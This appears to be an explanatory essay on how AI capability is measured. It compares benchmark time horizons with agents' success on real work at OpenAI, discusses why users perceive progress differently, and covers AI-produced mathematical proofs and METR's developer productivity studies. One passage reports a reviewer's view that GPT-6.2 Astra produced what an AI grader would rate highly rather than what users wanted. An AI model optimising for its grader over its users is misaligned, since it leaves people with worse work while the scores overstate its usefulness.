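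Some tests get closer to office work but still supply the background that an employee would have to find. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that it designed with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. Expert graders compared the models' work with people's without knowing which was which, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly every sector. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that the models did best on tasks that came with a brief, the data and clear requirements. They did less well in occupations that depend on building relationships slowly or working out what a client really wants.

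Training widens the difference because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can check code or mathematics almost at once, but someone who chooses a new research direction may not find out for a long time whether the choice was good. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, explains that this delay makes reinforcement learning harder to apply to such work. Models will therefore tend to improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even if no developer tries to raise a particular score.

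### Code that passes its tests

Test scores should carry over best in programming, since programmers run automatic tests on their own code. But the people who maintain a program also have to keep working with any code they add. In a small study, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet issues from real software projects, and the model's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR also checked for missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that was hard to read or maintain, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what models can do.

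The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers* describes a larger study that METR ran later. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, mixed with human solutions that the projects had already adopted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so the researchers measured the models against that level. A model with 34% of its solutions approved would score 50%.

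After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejections were about style, but in many cases the code did not fix the problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when a program did the scoring and about eight minutes when maintainers did.

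The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though the researchers considered this result statistically weaker. The gap in percentage points can grow even if maintainers stay equally strict. Suppose the odds that a maintainer accepts a solution are always a third of the odds that it passes the tests. A model that passes 10% of the time then has 4% of its solutions accepted. That rises to 25% for a model that passes 50% of the time and 75% for one that passes 90% of the time. The gap grows from 6 points to 25 and then shrinks to 15.

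### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published by OpenAI on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's research staff use agents. An AI agent classified the sessions, judging whether each task had succeeded and sorting the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and did not plot success rates based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

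From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose for both shorter and longer tasks, but the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also divided the agents' output among six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The success rates therefore cover only the work that researchers hand over, which leaves out much of what they find hardest to delegate.

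In its September post, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents running at once, for every eight hours of human work. The total includes hours in which an agent made no progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreports the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked.

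The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds some details to OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work:

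| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's definition, such a system does clearly specified research work while people direct it, and some of the tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. A month later its agents failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person a working day or a little less. Both statements can be true, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task with guidance meets OpenAI's definition, though most people would expect more of an intern.

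Between May and October, the agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, much faster than their success rate. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year after August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the two indexes combine different benchmarks, so the difference could be even smaller. Heavy use of agents is also recent, so if it helps, most of the benefit will appear in models that OpenAI has yet to finish.

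### A 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, used these data in November 2026 to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own data imply because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He gets nine minutes from a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model.

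METR had not published an 80% horizon for the models of autumn 2026, so Naam estimated one from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's earlier data, the horizon had roughly doubled with every five points on the index. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks more than 100-fold.

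Part of the factor of 33 is extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was Claude Mythos Preview's. Naam puts it at four hours, 15 times as long as 16 minutes, while METR's estimate in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times as long. The part of the factor beyond that depends on the rule about index points still holding for newer models.

Another part of the gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length. Naam accepts that METR's human times may be up to ten times too long for someone who knows the software. OpenAI did not time people. Its classifier estimated how long the work would take, possibly for a researcher who already knew the code. If so, a ten-hour task at METR could count as a one-hour task at OpenAI, creating a gap of up to tenfold even if agents did equally well in both places. As Naam notes, that would not explain the full 33-fold gap,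 but the remaining 3.3-fold gap would be only 1.7 doublings.

The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters, because some attempts in real work fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as a request that nobody could fulfil. If this happens to one task in ten, and the success curve is as shallow as OpenAI's October figures imply, these failures shorten the 80% horizon by about two thirds but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he believes uncertainty about it does not change his conclusions much. But a small error in estimating how many requests were impossible would change his 16-minute figure a lot.

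### Is the gap growing?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubles every four months, the gap delays the forecasts by about 20 months. Agents at OpenAI would then do in mid-2028 what benchmarks implied for October 2026. Google's 41-fold gap would make the delay about a month longer. Some forecasts already allow for such a delay. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters knew real tasks might be much harder than METR's, so adding another 20 months to their dates could count the same problem twice.

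The trend itself carries over unless the gap keeps growing. Naam argues that it does, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. His evidence for this comes only from OpenAI, since Google has published figures for just one period.

We can check it roughly against the success rates that OpenAI published for March and October. Taking the middle of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses gives these horizons:

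| Calculated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80%, Naam seems to be right, and the October figure matches his. At 50%, though, the trend in real work has been not much slower than in METR's tests. The two rows differ because success on long tasks rose so much that the fitted curve flattened, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at quite short tasks.

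The second row is weaker. It uses success rates on two- to eight-hour tasks to guess at tasks of about 15 minutes, and an error of a few points in any of the rates would change the result a lot. Naam had OpenAI's full chart, with data on shorter tasks, so his statement about 80% deserves more weight than this calculation.

The forecast depends heavily on which row the forecaster extends. The 80% horizon has to double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes to a month of work. It would reach that length in late 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in about 2041 if it doubles every 19 months.

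OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may come from changes in the tasks that researchers delegate. Researchers may learn which tasks an agent can manage and stop giving it the others, which would make progress look faster than it is. They may also give a better agent harder tasks, which could hide progress. For example, if 80% of the tasks in March are easy, and the agent completes 60% of those and 10% of the hard ones, its overall success rate is 50%. If half of the tasks in October are hard, and the agent completes 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, its overall rate falls to 45% even though it has improved at both. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

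An agent can also be useful long before it succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose a researcher could do a job in three hours but gives it to an agent first. Writing the instructions and checking the result take 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole job. With March's success rate of 23%, this takes 184 minutes on average, slightly more than the 180 minutes it takes without the agent. With October's 46%, it takes 142 minutes. Agents would have gone from slightly slowing the researcher down to saving about a fifth of the time, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The saving disappears if the check misses mistakes, and TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that looked finished often needed substantial correction.

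On present evidence, the size of the gap is a weak reason to reject a forecast of rapid progress. The slow growth at 80% is a better reason, especially for rejecting forecasts in which AI works for weeks without supervision. It counts less against a forecast that AI will speed up research while people still check the results. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, where METR found the largest acceleration, because the company has not published comparable figures. Naam calls this failure to publish irresponsible for a company that says its AI may soon double the pace of progress.

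### Work without an answer key

METR has tried to narrow the gap between tests and real work by testing models on messier tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with more open-ended and much longer tasks than those in the old suite. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported, based on the update, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

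These figures are second-hand, but they allow a comparison at 50% success, the level METR usually reports. A working week is about 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October figures. Over seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.9-fold, while the one calculated for OpenAI's real tasks grew 2.6-fold, so the gap at 50% would have widened by about half since March. That is a small change for data this rough, and most of it would disappear if the October success rate for the shorter tasks had been 50% instead of 46%.

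The same update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this result is directly relevant to how soon AI could take over that research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

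METR has also tried comparing how much an agent and people each have to spend to make the same improvement, instead of measuring tasks by how long they take a person. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two cost the same, and below that budget the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

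METR estimated that people in a contest to speed up training needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project but that many were not very original.

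Agents fell behind people as the budget grew, even though this contest has a clear score, a kind of feedback they usually use well. But the human costs are very uncertain, and so many people had worked on the problem by March that there were probably few easy improvements left. The trial also didn't include the newer models that researchers were using by autumn. It does show that agents had begun to make real improvements to a problem that skilled people had already worked on for nearly two years.

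At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers told the company that people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections of their own work, and researchers may well remember their own part best.

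## Why users see different rates of progress

Two people can use AI throughout the same year and report very different rates of progress. One may find the models greatly improved while the other still sees the same mistakes as a year earlier. They bring different tasks, and they may also use different models or have last tried a new one at different times. The gap between test scores and real work does not explain the difference, because both people are judging by real work. Most users also never see the strongest models, which companies have not released.

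### Karpathy's explanation

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI development at Tesla, wrote on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* used the post to describe a split between power users and doubters. Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap.

One reason, according to Karpathy, was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and let it shape their view of AI too much. They laughed at its mistakes and at viral videos of OpenAI's voice assistant answering badly when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. He argued that free and outdated models do not show what the newest coding agents can do.

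His other reason, which applies even to people who pay $200 a month, is that recent gains had been largest in technical work. A subscriber who uses AI for search, writing or advice would miss most of them. He thought programming had gained so much partly because developers can check code automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, while writing is much harder to score. Programming is also worth a lot to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

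The people most impressed by AI were therefore those who paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy described an agent that could work for an hour and coherently restructure a whole code base, while the free voice assistant still failed at very simple questions. He thought both groups were reporting accurately but talking past each other.

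Mathematics helps to separate his two explanations for the gains in programming, automatic checking and revenue. A computer can check a formal proof, but few customers will pay for one. AI's surge in mathematics in autumn 2026 therefore suggests that automatic checking matters more, although a famous proof is also good publicity for an AI company.

### Free, paid and unreleased models

Few AI users pay for it. In mid-2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one user in 18, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. In 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that only 3% of all AI users paid. People who run coding agents are a small part of the paying minority.

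Experts disagree about how much a subscription changes what people see. Eadicicco quotes two of them in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, a CNN report from February 2026. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned intern. James Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, because companies keep moving advanced features into their free products. That week Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it said came closer to the Opus models available only to subscribers. Both experts could be right if the free versions answer questions nearly as well but do less work on their own. Anthropic's Cowork agent, for example, required a plan costing at least $20 a month.

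Even the most expensive subscriptions limit how much people can use the strongest models. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's $200-a-month plan covers up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 each month, at the prices developers pay, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2. Heavy users have good reason to do most of their work with Opus, the weaker model.

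Some models are not for sale to the public. When Axios described the levels of access, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos only to a few trusted organisations, and OpenAI had first shown its Sol model to selected partners. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under American export controls. Its users lost access to their best model while, by METR's later account, Anthropic's internal models were improving about twice as fast as before.

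If free models were always nine months behind the best ones, free users would see the same improvements at the same speed, nine months later. They would see a different rate from users of the best models if the delay grew or if the pace had recently changed. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from about October 2025, so someone nine months behind would have begun to notice it only around July 2026. Free users may also see no change for a long time and then a sudden jump when a company replaces the free model.

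People who stop trying new models see no progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an opinion formed a year ago is based on models with an eighth of the current horizon, or a bit less than a third if it doubles every seven months.

### Short tasks and long tasks

Two people using the same model can see different rates of progress if one brings short tasks and the other brings long ones. The success curve for Claude Opus 4.5, worked out earlier from METR's measurements, illustrates this. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months and the slope of the curve stayed the same, the horizon would grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to a little over 19 hours in eight months.

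| Length of task for a person | Success before | Success after two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 63% |
| A working year (about 2,000 hours) | 3% | 6% |

If one user gives the model 20 five-minute tasks a week and another gives it five eight-hour tasks a week, both would see it complete about one more task each week. The extra task amounts to about five minutes of human work for the first user and a full working day for the second.

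The person with short tasks might not notice that the new model is better. The failure rate has fallen by more than half, from about 8.5% to 4%, but over 20 tasks that only reduces the average number of failures from 1.7 to 0.8. If this person compared one week on each model, the new model would, by chance, fail at least as often as the old one about 40% of the time.

At the other end of the table, a user who brings only enormous projects would see both the old and new models fail nearly every time. The largest change is on tasks that the old model completed about half the time.

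The example is only an illustration, because Opus 4.5's results did not follow the curve closely and METR had no year-long tasks. Things other than length also make tasks hard for AI, so a model may fail at a question a person answers in seconds.

OpenAI seems to have seen a similar effect among its users. In December 2025, Transformer relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was increasingly finding that better models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user. Transformer found this unsurprising because existing models were already more than good enough to suggest a film or answer a simple factual question. Everyday questions therefore show little difference between models, much like a saturated benchmark. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it fits Axios's report that nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly for basic information searches.

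### Two disappointing launches

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how a launch can mislead people about the pace of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that using it felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. ChatGPT was supposed to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer, but this switch broke on the first day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. OpenAI had also removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, whose friendly manner many people liked. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

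None of this is much evidence of how capable GPT-5 was. On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, it was 0.14 units ahead of OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, which is almost exactly in line with the long-run trend. It was 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4, so someone who switched from GPT-4 gained about seven times as much as someone who switched from o3. The people who followed AI most closely had already used o3, so they had the least reason to find GPT-5 impressive.

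OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained the model got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the user experience could be better.

The scores gave a more favourable picture, though not in every field. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a Chinese review whose title calls the criticism a little unfair, compares the new model with its predecessor:

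| Test | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | Up 5.2 points, at less than a third of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work | Up 9 points |
| GDPval v2, office work (OpenAI's own test) | Up 6.2 points, with 22% fewer tokens |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent index | No change |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on the coding index than the model it replaced. Programmers who saw no improvement may have been right about their own work, while scientists and office workers got a better model at a lower price.

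Mowshowitz suggests why a model can score well and still annoy people. He found Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, and Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". If Mowshowitz is right, the scores overstate how useful the model is, though they may still reflect a real improvement in solving hard problems.

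Google's Gemini Neon was much better received the same month. In his Thanksgiving roundup, Mowshowitz quotes one user who said it had solved problems that no other model, including Fable 5.2, could solve. OpenAI's and Google's customers could therefore form opposite impressions of AI as a whole in the same few weeks. Even people who compared the same models disagreed. The AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jeremy Howard praised Neon's writing, but the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was trying to get models to write detective fiction, thought Astra was easily the best at it.

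All these reviewers knew which model they were using, so its reputation and price may have affected their judgment. A blind comparison removes this effect by showing a person two answers without revealing which model wrote each one, but a single trial is still weak evidence of which model is better. Some public rankings of blind votes use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. More than a third of the people who compared two such models once would therefore prefer the weaker one.

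### Great at proofs, bad at explaining them

On 23 November, six days after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, three computer scientists credited it with the main ideas in a solution to a decades-old problem. The problem was to find the shortest set of links that joins every point in a network, without random choices and with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the network's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as saying that the ideas came from the model "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They used its highest effort settings, then checked and simplified the work themselves. Their paper is a preprint, but they are specialists with no apparent reason to understate their own part in it.

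So the model that struggled to work out what ordinary users wanted could also produce the central ideas of a research paper. Because its capabilities are so jagged, neither the complaints nor the paper is a good guide to what it will do for somebody else.

Mathematicians have also found that AI can be much better at proving things than at explaining them. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems remain hard for computers even when an approximate answer is enough. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, thought its construction was completely new and bizarre. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her complaint that the paper was too badly written to read without help from AI. She asked Astra for the key claims, and it gathered them from all over the paper.

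The most famous proof came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n is close to what we would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with a difference never much larger than the square root of n. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

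A day later the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not something similar.
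- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

An error would now have to get past all these checkers. Before the certification, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. Mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

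Many mathematicians were astonished. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to live to see even the weaker version that OpenAI proved in October, and he called the new result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the result as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

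Others thought the proof gave mathematicians little of what they want. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof. Before the Lean community certified it, the association also doubted that anyone could be fully certain it was correct. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

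The complaint about understanding may weaken with time. Within days, Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, though a shorter computer proof is still not an explanation. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas themselves.

These mathematicians all judged the same result in the same week, so differences in access or timing cannot explain why they disagreed. Those who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true saw an enormous advance, but those who wanted to know why have so far gained much less. The association, one of the critics, is worried because it considers these systems powerful, and it wants democratic control over the companies that own them.

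The user's skill also mattered. Alpöge says he led Claude to a promising combination of two ideas before it "far outpaced" him, in an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Someone without Alpöge's training could have used the same model and not found the proof.

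It is unclear how much we can infer from this success about other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, someone using AI to plan a wedding would be right to report little progress even in the month when AI solved a 167-year-old problem.

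### What if most people have no use for it?

Pew Research Center figures cited by Axios show that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while only 16% expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Most people who dislike AI are therefore probably not complaining that progress has stopped, and public opinion does not divide neatly into impressed users and unimpressed non-users. These figures do not separate frequent users from occasional ones.

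People who use AI more may also be more positive about it. In an Anthropic study of 2,000 Claude users, which Mowshowitz summarises, most were positive about AI's effects overall. But people who like AI are more likely to use Claude, and Anthropic and Pew asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not show that using AI changes anyone's mind. Anthropic's March 2026 economic report, cited by Axios, found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. They may have learned to use the models better, or people whose work suits AI may be more likely to keep using it.

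Karpathy's explanation implies that unimpressed people would change their minds if they used better models for harder technical work. Benedict Evans, who suspects that ChatGPT lacks a clear use, sees the same pattern but blames the product rather than its users. On this view, saying that people would be impressed if they were programmers does not defend AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI has already transformed most people's lives, but a weak argument about the rate of progress, because models can improve quickly at work that most people never do. Similarly, engineers can measure how fast aircraft design tools improve, even though most people have no use for them.

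In the passage Willison quotes, Evans also says OpenAI wants advertising to pay for giving its most powerful models to people who don't subscribe, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. The result could help explain why these users saw so little progress. If they do use it more, poor access was part of the reason. If they have the best models and still only look things up, the reason is more likely to be the tasks they bring or the product itself.

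## How well users judge the help they get from AI

To judge how much AI helped, a user has to estimate how the same work would have gone without it. People can therefore describe correctly what a model did for them and still be wrong about how much time it saved. In the best experiment on this question, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR ran the experiment with tools from early 2025 and has found it hard to repeat because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

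### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial with 16 developers. All of them regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

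1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as faults to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

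On tasks where the coin toss allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they had to work without generative AI. The developers had defined the tasks before the coin toss, so access to AI could not affect which tasks the researchers compared.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers divided the average time with AI by the average time without it, after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. They also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI:

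| | Effect of AI on time | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the lower end, the developers' estimate afterwards would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

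The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference is hard to notice among so few. That explains why they missed the slowdown, but not why they thought AI had sped them up.

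The trial's main weakness is its small size. The task times were also self-reported, though the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. Noting the time spent on a task just after finishing it is much easier than estimating how long the task would have taken without AI.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools in a setting that suited them badly. The developers knew their projects very well, and they reported that AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge a contributor needs. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that someone starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained a lot from the same tools.

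The gap between users' estimates and the measured effect has more lasting importance, because a better model does not make it easier to know how long the work would have taken without AI. But the size of the gap may well have changed, and according to METR, no other study has both measured AI's effect on a group of people and asked them to estimate it. Subtracting 40 points from every speedup users report today would therefore be a mistake.

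### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Taking 4% less time means working 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound on present uplift.

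METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that gained most from AI:

- More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their work without AI. One from the original study was torn about returning and told METR, "I really like using AI!"
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants said that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.
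- Some did not finish tasks after the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can make an experiment greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%.

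Even task times had become harder to measure. Developers who use agents often start one on a task and then work on something else, so they have trouble saying how long the first task took. Some also produced better work with AI, with more tests or documentation, which a comparison of times leaves out.

METR has considered several other designs, each with drawbacks. Assigning everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from holding any back, but it would make the work less realistic. Having each person use AI for everything or for nothing would make the keenest AI users even less willing to join. METR calls its new data "very weak evidence" for how much AI's help has grown, and the data cover tools only up to late 2025. But they make it unwise to quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools.

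### Speed and value

Since experiments have become difficult, researchers rely more on asking people. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, ahead of software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). The survey distinguished between speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they produced. It asked about value in three ways:

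- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median for speed was 3x. The first and third questions should give nearly the same result, since someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that half of the value would have been missing, but METR found a meaningful difference. The uplift people report therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

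METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 in retrospect and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The AI Futures Project forecasts a much faster rise. Kokotajlo's central estimate is that uplift minus one doubles every five months for engineers at the leading companies, which would turn 2x into about 6.3x in a year. Most respondents work elsewhere, so their forecast and his could both be right.

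The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other participants came through its staff's contacts or from X. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more realistic, though the employees may have overcorrected.

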